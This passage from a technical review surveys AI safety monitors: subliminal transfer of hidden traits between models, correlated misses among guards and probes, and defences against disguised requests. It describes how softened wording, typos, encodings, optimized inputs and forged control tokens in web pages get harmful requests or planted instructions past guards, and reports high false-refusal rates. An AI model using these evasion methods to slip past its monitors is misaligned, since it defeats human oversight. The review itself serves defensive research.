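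The signal's location is less clear in number lists. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work found it in a small set of tokens, at the rare points where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Ignoring those tokens during training mostly removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data also destroyed the effect, which suggests that order matters.

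Tang and colleagues found that how much of the effect comes from number frequencies depends on the model. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Where frequencies carry the signal, a statistical comparison with numbers from a clean copy of the teacher might reveal a difference, as it could for a hidden message, but not necessarily which trait the difference carries.

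### A fragile effect that tests can miss

Researchers disagree about how easily subliminal learning happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it is a fragile side effect of LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect was strongest when the added set was of medium size and vanished when they trained all of the model's weights. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of their small Pythia model. LoRA is therefore not necessary, although it may still make the effect much more likely in larger models.

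Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the system prompt used in training, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favorite animals. Without a system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. This dependence makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to influence a model, but a safety test that doesn't use the training system prompt could miss an acquired trait.

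A test that checks only for the teacher's trait can also miss a related trait that the student has acquired. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire traits similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the original. For example, if a teacher likes emerald, a student might come to prefer a related color.

A biased model can pass on a preference to a student that receives none of its writing. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the biased model acted only as a judge that scored the student's answers, and its preference sometimes reached the student through those scores. The result was inconsistent across 48 combinations of student, judge, material and trait, and the researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student's.

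Developers could instead examine how training changed the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify acquired traits by comparing those changes with directions that represent particular words in the original model. The method does not require access to the training data, so it does not depend on finding any trace of the trait in the text.

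## Do monitors miss the same things as the models they watch?

Monitors often miss the same harmful requests that the model they protect fails to refuse. The best evidence comes from requests worded indirectly in ordinary English, and it doesn't show whether a shared tokenizer contributes. The overlap matters because a monitor adds safety only when it catches something the model would have acted on, and a second monitor helps only if it catches something the first one missed.

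### How much a second monitor adds

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the same requests defeat both, the pair still misses 20%, and the second monitor has added nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between, where p and q are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

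joint misses = pq + ρ √[p(1 − p) q(1 − q)]

With p and q both at 0.2, the square root is 0.16, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 12%. That is three times the 4% expected if the misses were independent, but still below the 20% for one monitor alone. The formula applies only when both monitors check the same input, and it leaves out false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless messages can together flag up to 2%.

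Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested monitors on 560 examples of dangerous actions by AI agents. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. Choosing judges from different companies helped little.

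The rules were useful because they missed different actions than the judges did, but they were not reliable. They missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud computing, which they were not designed to cover. An update for that subject cut their overall miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but it did not improve any group of three judges, because every group already caught the additional actions. Nobody was trying to evade the monitors in this test, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

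Correlated misses do not prove that two monitors share a flaw, because some cases may be hard for any monitor. Suppose half of all requests are easy and each monitor misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each monitor misses 70%. Within each half, the misses are independent. Each monitor then misses 37.5% of all requests. If their misses were also independent overall, both would miss the same request 14% of the time, but they actually do so almost 25% of the time. The correlation between their misses is 0.45, although the monitors have nothing in common except which requests they find hard.

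Real safeguards show a similar effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards, one at a time, on an older open model and compared which harmful requests got through each. The average correlation between pairs of safeguards was 0.585, excluding the one strong guard. But two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model correlated at 0.620, so the pattern can appear without safeguards. After the researchers controlled for how easily each request got through the unprotected model, the average fell to 0.171. In Yang's data, difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it.

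### Requests that get past both

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether monitors catch the harmful requests that a model would answer. The study took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all with the same aim. AI models wrote the new versions and checked that the aim had not changed. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 and agreed that the aim was unchanged in 97% and 100% of cases. They could usually pick out the indirect version but often disagreed with the intended order of the other two.

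Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, and counted a request as answered if at least one response gave harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. For 297 of these, two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful when judged against the original request, so Gemma was usually not just answering a milder question.

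Seven monitors then classified the same requests. Four were text guards, and two were probes on Gemma's activations. One probe read only the last token of the request, while the other learned which tokens to weight. The seventh monitor, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot messages. The table gives percentages except in the last column.

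| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect, refused by Gemma | Indirect, answered by Gemma | Missed among the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94 | 15 | 26 | 4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99 | 40 | 55 | 26 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99 | 54 | 63 | 47 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76 | 59 | 63 | 55 | 153 |
| Last-token probe | 94 | 43 | 67 | 21 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99 | 45 | 71 | 22 | 259 |
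| Latent Guard | 87 | 44 | 66 | 24 | 261 |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. Llama Guard flagged 94% of blunt requests, which would look good on an ordinary benchmark, but Gemma refused nearly all of those. Llama Guard caught only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

Part of the problem is the threshold. When Karne allowed 10% false positives, WildGuard's misses among the 344 fell from 177 to 39, but Llama Guard still missed 272. Few services could accept flagging one in ten ordinary messages. The figures also depend on which ordinary messages are used to set the threshold. With a different collection of chatbot messages, WildGuard missed 258 instead of 177.

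The combined results of the four guards showed the gap in all eight categories of harm, and the monitors' verdicts changed between versions of the same request. These findings suggest that wording contributed to the gap, and that it did not arise only because Gemma answered the milder requests while the monitors flagged the more serious ones. "Wording" here covers several differences, because the indirect versions were longer than the blunt ones, with a median of 46 tokens against 32, and often framed the request differently.

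### What softer wording changes inside a guard

Karne measured how strongly each request registered as harmful in Gemma's activations, using the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, much as Wolf and colleagues did for refusal. Across the 344 requests, this reading fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations between the blunt version and the version that Gemma answered. Latent Guard applies a threshold to the same reading, so it misses a request when the reading drops below that threshold. A similar reading inside Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1 of that model's standard deviations.

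To test whether the change in activations affected the verdict, Karne took half of the requests and averaged the difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on their blunt and indirect wordings. The test used indirect requests from the other half, limited to those Gemma had answered. Qwen3Guard normally flagged 26% of these. Adding the average difference to its activations, without changing the text, made it respond as if the wording were blunter.

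| Vector added | Flagged at half strength | Flagged at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt minus indirect | 91% | 100% |
| The same, with the harm direction removed | 57% | 85% |
| Blunt minus indirect, from harmless requests only | 70% | 96% |
| Random vector of the same length | 28% | 26% |

A vector derived from harmless requests had nearly the same effect at full strength, even though it contains nothing about harmful aims. This suggests Qwen3Guard partly treats blunt language itself as a sign of danger. The experiment covered only one guard and one way of finding the vector. Removing a single harm direction may also leave other information about harm in place.

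These results suggest that separately developed models can acquire the same shortcut, because none of the four text guards is built on Gemma. Similar training data could explain this, though Karne did not test where the shortcut came from. The results concern wording and are not direct evidence about tokenization, since every version was readable English with no hidden or altered characters. They also do not show that the models represent harm in the same internal form, or that they would fail on the same encoded requests.

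### Why stacking helped so little

With each monitor at its own threshold, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. But the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary messages. When Karne loosened gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold to flag the same 1.8%, it missed 116 requests by itself, so adding WildGuard caught only eight more at the same rate of false alarms.

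Karne also limited each pair to a combined false positive rate of 1%. When a pair flagged a request if either monitor did, none of the 21 possible pairs beat the best single monitor, and all seven monitors together missed 184 requests. When Karne averaged the two monitors' scores instead, one pair beat the best single monitor, missing 133 requests.

Stacking failed largely because each monitor, already weak on indirect requests, needed a stricter threshold to stay within the 1% limit. Overlap in the requests they missed was a smaller problem. If the monitors' misses had been independent, the best pair would have missed 149 requests under that limit, and Karne counted 163. Across all 21 pairs, the excess over independence averages about nine requests. The monitors are therefore more alike in the kind of request they handle poorly than in the particular requests they miss.

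Some combinations of monitors may still be useful. Pairs that joined gpt-oss-safeguard with a probe or Latent Guard missed almost exactly as many requests as expected if the two monitors' misses were independent. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' finding that text classifiers and probes pick up partly different signals. But 17% to 25% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts changed between runs at this threshold, and random changes could also make its misses look independent.

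### Teaching a guard to ignore bluntness

Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the remaining 197. The table gives, as percentages, the share of answered indirect requests that each version caught, two false-positive rates, and the average share of harmful requests caught on 24 other test sets. The first false-positive rate is for harmless messages in indirect wording, and the second is for harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

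| Extra training data | Answered requests caught | False positives: indirect | False positives: alarming words | Caught on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44.2 |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42.2 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46.1 |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 97.8 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64.0 |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 88.9 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55.3 |
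| The same, plus safe requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing verdicts on harmless text | 87.6 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 52.4 |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings nearly closed the gap but made the guard treat indirect language as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings corrected most of this problem. Every retrained version still often flagged harmless requests that contained alarming words. The version that reduced these false positives most also caught fewer requests that used persuasion, at 23.4% compared with 36.1%.

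Another common remedy is to add safe prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. When Karne added 1,350 of these to the balanced training data, the share of harmful prompts the guard caught on the other tests fell from 55.3% to 44.1%, back to the original guard's level. Many of the safe prompts used indirect language, so the guard apparently learned to treat that style as harmless. If a writing style appears only among harmful or only among harmless training examples, a guard can learn to judge prompts by that style instead of their content.

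### Sharing an input can matter more than sharing a model

Monitors can also fail together because they rely on the same misleading document. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) compared the effect of sharing a document with the effect of sharing a model. The study ran four small open models on each of three records about a payment, which made twelve monitors and 66 pairs of monitors. Attackers tried to make the monitors block correct payments or approve fraudulent ones.

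| Goal of the attack | Correlation with reading the same record | Correlation with using the same model family |
|---|---|---|
| Block correct payments | 0.698 | 0.171 |
| Approve fraudulent payments | 0.771 | −0.208 |

The figures are rank correlations between what two monitors had in common and how often they failed together. For both goals, reading the same record predicted joint failure much better than using the same model did. This is partly a result of the experiment's design, because planted text could reach only the monitors that read the record containing it. Even so, a company that runs three different models on one forged invoice may get less protection than it expects.

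### Evidence that the monitor never receives

Some violations cannot be detected from the input a monitor receives, however capable the monitor is. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) studied an assistant that might reveal one customer's information to another. If the assistant states a plausible delivery address, a monitor that reads only that conversation cannot tell whose address it is.

Xu measures monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations they flag and the share of clean conversations they pass. Let d be the difference between the two kinds of conversation, from 0 if they look statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. For any monitor that reads one conversation:

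balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + d/2

At d = 0, no monitor can score above 50%, however capable it is. The limit rises to 75% at d = 0.5 and 100% at d = 1. Retokenization is a simple example of d = 0 for a monitor that reads only a text log of the prompt, because the log does not record token boundaries.

Monitors can also fail to use information they receive. In one test, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood type where the customer had asked for an address. This made d equal to 1, and a 20-line program scored 100%, but nine language models averaged 60.9%. The nine included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are old by now, so current models may do better. Adding one sentence that told the monitor to check whether the value suited the question raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. When the value gave no clue, they scored at chance even with that sentence, as the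 limit requires.

To detect the remaining leaks, a monitor needs more evidence. An operator can run the same request again after changing the other customer's data. If the assistant's answer changes too, it probably depended on that data. Xu tested several versions of this comparison:

| What the monitor received | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 50.5% | 50.4% (told to imagine a second run) |
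| The conversation and a real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The conversation and the correct stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run didn't help because the models usually repeated the value they had already seen. Their imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Real evidence helped, but most models also needed to be told what to compare.

Even with a second run, the monitor must compare the right part of the response. When it compared only the information the customer had requested, it caught 99.7% of leaks in that information but just 1.4% of leaks in another detail that the assistant mentioned. When it compared everything, it caught 90.4% of those other leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean conversations, because harmless details changed between runs too.

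Two leading AI models missed the same flaw in an earlier version of Xu's test. Both had approved all 40 scenarios as impossible to judge from one conversation, but Xu then found that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. This clue invalidated three of the study's early findings.

### What a probe can and cannot inherit

A probe reads the monitored model's interpretation of the input, so it could be especially useful when that model can decode inputs that a separate guard cannot. For example, some companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data, and an attacker can use encoded data to teach a model to answer encoded harmful requests.

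*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested four ways of detecting such requests on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows the range of results across seven encodings.

| Monitor | Encoded harmful requests detected |
|---|---|
| Text moderation service | 0–0.2% |
| Separate general-purpose model | 45.8–100% |
| The fine-tuned model judging its own input | 87.4–99.9% |
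| Probe on the fine-tuned model | 96.8–100% |

The probe detected at least 96.8% of requests even in the three encodings absent from its training data. But every encoded request in the benchmark was harmful, so the probe may have learned to recognize encoded text instead of harm. A probe trained only on plain text did much worse, and adding one family of encodings to its training helped a great deal. The researchers take this as a sign that the probe learned a general representation of harm, but learning to recognize encodings would produce the same pattern. The two language-model monitors have a similar problem, because they were instructed to reject encrypted messages. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

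A probe can also repeat the monitored model's mistakes. In Karne's study, the two probes were 3.2 times as likely to catch an indirect request when Gemma refused it as when Gemma answered it, a wider gap than for any text guard except Llama Guard. When Gemma's activations represent a request as less harmful, a probe that relies on the same signal is likely to miss it too. Wolf and colleagues' refusal probe failed similarly on retokenized requests. Reading a guard's activations may help when the guard represents the danger without acting on it, but it can't recover information the guard never represented.

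Probes also make mistakes that the monitored model does not. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) trained a probe to detect malicious requests from Llama 3.1's activations at the end of the user's message. Adding about three ordinary typing errors per message reduced detection from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-positive rate. The errors rarely changed what the user was asking for. Across the study's tests, an AI judge found that the original and altered messages had the same intent in 94.6% of pairs.

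The errors did so much damage partly because the probe read only one position. In the models tested, a typo rotated the activation at that token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, but in Llama less than 15% of the change remained about ten tokens later. Moving the probe a few tokens later, past a short fixed text, cut the loss from 12.0 to 0.6 percentage points. Errors spread through the whole message were harder to handle. With a typo in every second word, probes that combined all positions lost roughly 4 to 17 points.

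An attacker can weaken a monitor more than ordinary typos do. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 caught 89% of plain harmful requests but none of 100 optimized to evade it. A separate guard blocked 96% of requests optimized against the guard itself. The comparison favors the guard somewhat, because the search could check every candidate against the probe but only some against the slower guard. When the monitored model had stronger safety training, the same kind of probe blocked 49% of the optimized requests.

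### Does sharing a tokenizer make joint misses more likely?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this question, which would compare monitors that differ mainly in whether they share the monitored model's tokenizer. In the nearest experiment, Geh and colleagues tested Llama Guard, which shares a tokenizer with Llama 3, and Google's ShieldGemma, which shares one with Gemma 2. Retokenizing harmful requests to make the main model comply also made the guards more likely to pass them, with some bypass rates above 20%.

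This result shows that retokenization can affect a guard as well as the model it protects, at least if the guard receives the altered tokens. Guards that receive plain text normally do not receive those tokens. The result does not show that sharing a tokenizer caused the misses, because the experiment did not include a guard with a different tokenizer for comparison.

Other evidence is indirect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or had the same architecture. Across 349 models, each factor raised agreement by about 7 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. But related models usually share training data and methods as well as a tokenizer, so the study can't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

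Karne's results do not point to a large effect either. Qwen3Guard comes from the same family as Qwen3-32B. When Qwen3-32B replaced Gemma as the protected model, Qwen3Guard missed 293 (62%) of the 470 requests that Qwen answered only when they were softened, compared with 71% of the corresponding requests for Gemma. WildGuard's miss rate barely changed, from 51% to 49%. This comparison is rough because Gemma and Qwen answered different requests. All of the text was also ordinary English, where differences between tokenizers probably matter least.

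Yang's data included 65 dangerous actions with encoded or otherwise disguised commands. Pairs of language-model judges were less likely to both miss these than to both miss other actions of similar difficulty. A shared weakness with disguised text would produce the opposite result. However, each pair had at most three joint misses on these actions, too few to rule out a moderate effect of this kind.

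A better test could build on the fourteen models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with different tokenizers but the same architecture and data sources. Researchers could train at least two guards for each tokenizer and give them all the same ordinary, misspelled and encoded requests. If pairs of guards with the same tokenizer missed more of the same requests than other pairs did, after adjusting for difficulty, the tokenizer would be a likely cause.

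## Which defences restore what the monitor cannot see, and what do they cost?

Cleaning up characters, decoding text and transcribing images can all make a guard's input closer to what the model receives. Some of these steps have almost no drawbacks, but those that add the most new material to the guard's input also make it block many more harmless requests. Developers can also change the system that reads the input instead of the input itself, for example through consistency training or by retraining a guard on varied wording.

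### Cleaning the characters

Unicode often has several encodings for what is the same text to a reader, and normalization replaces them with one. *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode recognizes two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different encodings of the same character, such as "é" as a single code or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that may look different, such as ordinary and full-width letters. Normalization handles only these two, so most filters add further steps.

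| Step | What it changes | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical normalization (NFC) | Gives each character one encoding | Very little |
| Compatibility normalization (NFKC) | Also turns full-width and mathematical letters into plain ones | Distinctions that carry meaning; 2⁵ becomes 25 |
| Look-alike mapping | Replaces letters from other scripts with the Latin letters they resemble | Real words in those scripts |
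| Stripping | Deletes invisible characters | Some Indic scripts, combined emoji, and word breaks in Thai or Khmer |

The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text. It considers NFKC most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers, because NFKC loses information.

The best measurements come from tests of AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text. Disguised characters can mislead these detectors much as they mislead guards. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike characters fooled a detector 41% of the time. NFKC left that rate unchanged because it does not convert letters between scripts, while look-alike mapping cut it to 2%.

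*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) combined stripping, NFKC and a table of 47 look-alike pairs. This exactly restored 97% of the documents that had invisible characters inserted. Cleaning also cut the share of altered human texts that one detector wrongly attributed to AI from 98.5% to 1.0%. Unicode's full list of look-alikes did worse than the short table. It removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the short table, but detection did not recover. It also made four of nine detectors wrongly attribute more unaltered human text to AI, perhaps because it rewrites some ordinary characters.

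*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) found that cleaning text just before a detector reads it worked well, but cleaning the training data removed disguised examples the detector could have learned from.

Stripping invisible characters does the most harm in scripts that need them. Software for a translation project in *Beyond Vanilla Fine-Tuning* (2025) replaced the zero-width joiner with a space, which corrupts Sinhala, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers had to write a program to restore the joiner in common Sinhala letter combinations. Emoji are affected too. Without joiners, a family emoji splits into separate people, and without tag characters, the flag of Scotland becomes a plain black flag. Security tools can cause the same damage, since the filter in *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing AI assistants, deletes joiners along with other invisible characters.

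A careful filter needs rules for each script and context. *grapheme-kit* (2026) removes joiners from Tamil but applies different rules to Sinhala. A filter for tag characters can make an exception for valid flag emoji, as Microsoft did in its email search. Normalization can also help speakers of these languages. In *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024), giving dotted letters a consistent encoding raised a grammar-analysis score by 0.29 points with almost no overhead.

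Operators can also keep two copies of a text. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans scanned books, uses heavily normalized text only to find matching passages and never shows it to readers. A guard could similarly check a heavily cleaned copy while leaving the user's text intact. But if software strips invisible characters only from the guard's copy, the guard misses any instruction written in those characters, and the model still receives it. The guard therefore has to check both copies, or the model has to receive the cleaned one.

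### Counting characters per token

Cleaning does nothing for a cipher made of ordinary letters. However, tokenizers split such text into unusually small pieces, and Zychlinski and Kainan use this as a warning sign:

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

An ordinary 400-character message might take 100 tokens, or 4.0 characters per token, while an encoded message of the same length might take 260 tokens, or about 1.5 characters per token. The filter flags a message if this ratio is below a threshold, which the researchers set at 2.69 for Qwen 3, 2.71 for Llama 3.2, 2.81 for Gemma 3 and 2.92 for GPT-4o. All four thresholds would pass the first message and flag the second. The filter takes very little compute to run, but it does not help a guard read the message, and it treats harmless and harmful encoded text alike.

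Zychlinski and Kainan tested about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each. The filter correctly classified 99.7% to 99.9% of all texts, depending on the tokenizer, and at least 99.1% of the texts in each disguise. They apparently chose the thresholds using the same data, so these figures may be slightly too high.

They report no separate false-positive rate, but their results allow an estimate. For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical on four of the five disguises. This would happen if nearly all the errors were false alarms on the ordinary prompts, which were the same in every comparison. If so, and if half the texts in each comparison were ordinary, the false-positive rate would be twice the error rate, or about 0.4% for Llama 3.2, 0.8% for Qwen 3 and GPT-4o, and 1.2% for Gemma 3.

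The researchers give no false-positive rate for code, where false alarms seem more likely. *CASHEWS* (2026), which prepares code for security scanning by language models, notes that strings with few recognizable patterns take more tokens for the same amount of text. Harmless code full of keys or compressed data could therefore fall below the threshold. A different kind of filter, the rule-based scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), also raised false alarms, mainly on Hebrew text, code blocks and tutorials with numbered steps, though the test had only 50 samples.

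In Chinese and Arabic, the count separates ordinary and encoded text much less well. A Chinese character can stand for a whole word, so even ordinary Chinese has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan's remedy is to run the text through GPT-2's tokenizer as well, which often needs several tokens for one Chinese character. When software turns those tokens back into text one at a time, each fragment yields at least one character, so the pieces together are longer than the original:

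ratio = total length of the separately decoded tokens / length of the text

The ratio is 1 for English, even in a cipher, and above 1 for Chinese and Arabic. A three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens, for a ratio of at least 2. The filter can use this difference to treat Chinese and Arabic text separately instead of flagging it. The researchers did not study encoded text in those scripts.

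An encoded passage inside a long ordinary message may not lower the average enough to trigger the filter. The researchers therefore apply the count to short runs of tokens, such as five at a time, but they report no error rate for this version. Checking more runs also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of the 25 runs in a harmless 125-token message had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the message would have a 22% chance of triggering the filter.

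### Keeping control tokens out of untrusted text

A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. Control tokens mark where the operator's instructions end, where the user's message begins and which text came from a tool. In open models, the written form of each control token is public, and the tokenizer normally converts it into the real token wherever it occurs. An attacker can therefore write a control token into a web page, and the model may treat the text after it as a new message. A monitor that reads only a text log cannot tell the forged token from a real one.

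*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 widely downloaded chat tokenizers and found that all of them turned marker text in a user's message into control tokens. A commonly recommended setting blocks only the tokens that a model's developer has labeled "special". With that setting on, 56.6% of the tokenizers were still open to forgery. The exposed tokens were most often the markers for tool calls and reasoning, which AI agents depend on.

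The remedy is to encode untrusted text without the table that links marker text to control tokens, so that nothing an attacker writes can produce a control token. The software that assembles the conversation inserts the real control tokens by number.

To test this, the researchers made 16,415 altered versions of marker text. Without a defense, 27.3% of them placed a control token in the model's input. The recommended setting reduced this to 5.1%, and the new method reduced it to 0.0%. The 0.0% result follows from the method's design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

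Filters that delete or replace marker text also stopped all of the altered versions, but they change what the user wrote, which matters when, for example, a programmer asks a model about a chat log. On 200 questions about text containing markers, models answered 59.9% correctly with the new method, 24.1% with the best filter and 8.5% with no defense. On ordinary tasks, accuracy was 88.9% with the method and 89.1% without it, and the difference came from one model whose output varies between runs.

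The guarantee covers control tokens but not prompt injection in general. The table shows how often models followed a planted instruction, in percent. The figures are averages over five open models, except those for tool results, which only two of the models support.

| What introduces the instruction | Standard tokenization | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Forged user message | 99.9 | 92.8 |
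| Forged operator instructions | 46.9 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | 33.1 | 7.4 |

In a forged user message, text that only looked like a marker fooled models nearly as well as a real control token. Models were more likely to comply with forged operator instructions when the marker was lookalike text rather than a real token, because the planted text then stayed inside the user's current message.

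The method helped more when the operator had also told the model to treat the user's message as data. With that instruction alone, Llama 3.1 followed 4.1% of plain planted instructions but 98.3% of those in a forged user message. Adding the method reduced the 98.3% to 50.0%. Training another model to separate instructions from data kept attack success to at most 0.3%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 11.4 percentage points.

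### Decoding before the guard checks

Software that recognizes an encoding can translate the message into plain language before a guard checks it. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds a step before Llama Guard 3 that looks for three disguises and restores the English text. It also fine-tunes the guard on examples of attacks. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests blocked.

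| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| A standard computer encoding | 2.6 | 98.7 |
| A simple cipher | 4.8 | 84.9 |
| Translation into a less common language | 32.7 | 76.3 |

Decoding may explain less of this improvement than it appears to. Llama Guard blocked 57.7% of requests across ten types of attack, some of which use no encoding. Decoding alone raised this to 76.2%, fine-tuning alone to 92.3%, and both together to 94.1%, so decoding added only 1.8 percentage points to the fine-tuned guard. But the fine-tuned guard may have learned to recognize the disguises rather than the harmful content, because every training example was harmful and the same attack types and underlying requests appeared in both training and testing.

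On 2,000 harmless English instructions, the false-positive rate rose from 0.13% to 1.12%. The researchers did not test harmless encoded messages or harmless messages in other languages, so the harm gap on the disguised text is unknown. They also did not measure how well the decoding works on other encodings or how much it slows a system down.

### Giving a guard the text in a picture

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues tested a more general decoder than DecipherGuard, whose designers knew which disguises to expect. The attacker could choose among eleven encodings, five in text and six in images. The protected model first transcribes any picture, then restates the request in plain language. The guard checks the restatement, and if it passes, the model answers the original request.

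The study tested five guards and two protected models, Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and InternVL3 (8 billion). It used 100 harmful requests, plus harmless ones from a collection designed to trigger mistaken refusals, so the rates for harmless requests are much higher than they would be for ordinary messages.

Four of the guards accept only text. When the harmful request was in a picture, they blocked none on their own and 67% to 90% after transcription. The table comes from a separate run with Qwen2.5-VL and shows how many percentage points transcription added to each guard's block rates.

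| Guard | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | +84 | +69 |
| Qwen3Guard | +80 | +70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +70 | +9 |
| ThinkGuard | +69 | +26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (reads images) | +17 | +28 |

For every 10 points of extra protection from transcription, Llama Guard blocked about 1.3 points more harmless requests and WildGuard about 8.2. Much of this increase comes from how strict the guard already was. With WildGuard but no transcription, the system refused 79% of harmless requests in text but only 17% of those in pictures, because WildGuard could not read the pictures. With transcription, WildGuard applied its usual standard to both.

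Restating the request in plain language reduced false alarms for pictures, but it also reduced protection. WildGuard blocked 92% of harmful pictures when it received the raw transcript and about 69% when it received the restatement. The share of harmless pictures it blocked fell from 69% to about 48%. The restatements kept only 40% of the original request's important words, while the transcripts kept 80%.

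The defence also depends on how accurately the protected model transcribes the pictures. InternVL3's restatements preserved the original request in 83% of pictures, compared with 61% for Qwen2.5-VL.

### Why an average understates the risk

Studies often report the average success rate of the attacks they test. But an attacker who can try all of them needs only one to work:

combined success = share of requests for which at least one attack works

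Suppose four attacks each succeed on a different one of four requests. The average success rate is 25%, but an attacker who tries all four attacks can get every request answered. In *Blind, Not Weak*, the average success rate against Qwen2.5-VL with a guard alone was between 17% and 20%, but at least one attack succeeded on between 66% and 84% of requests, about four times the average.

The difference between average and combined success can grow as a defence improves. With WildGuard and decoding, nine of the eleven attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average across all eleven was 11%. Combined success was 68%, because the other two attacks worked on many requests. The combined figure assumes that an attacker can keep trying without consequences, so a service that suspends accounts after several blocked requests might do better. But a real attacker can choose from more than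 eleven encodings.

### Why no configuration was both safe and usable

To recover what decoding lost, Zhang and colleagues added a recheck, in which the guard also reads the text as it was before decoding. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL. Each cell shows combined attack success, then the share of harmless requests refused by the guard or the model, both in percent. Without a guard, combined attack success was 89%, and the model refused 26% of harmless requests.

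| Guard | Guard alone | With decoding | With decoding and recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 / 48 | 68 / 62 | 43 / 83 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 / 49 | 68 / 62 | 50 / 83 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 / 65 | 71 / 59 | 63 / 85 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 / 29 | 78 / 33 | 49 / 36 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 / 44 | 81 / 47 | 58 / 62 |

Across both protected models, none of the 30 configurations kept attack success at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests. None lowered attack success to 40% at any refusal rate. The researchers chose these limits to describe their results and had not set them in advance as targets.

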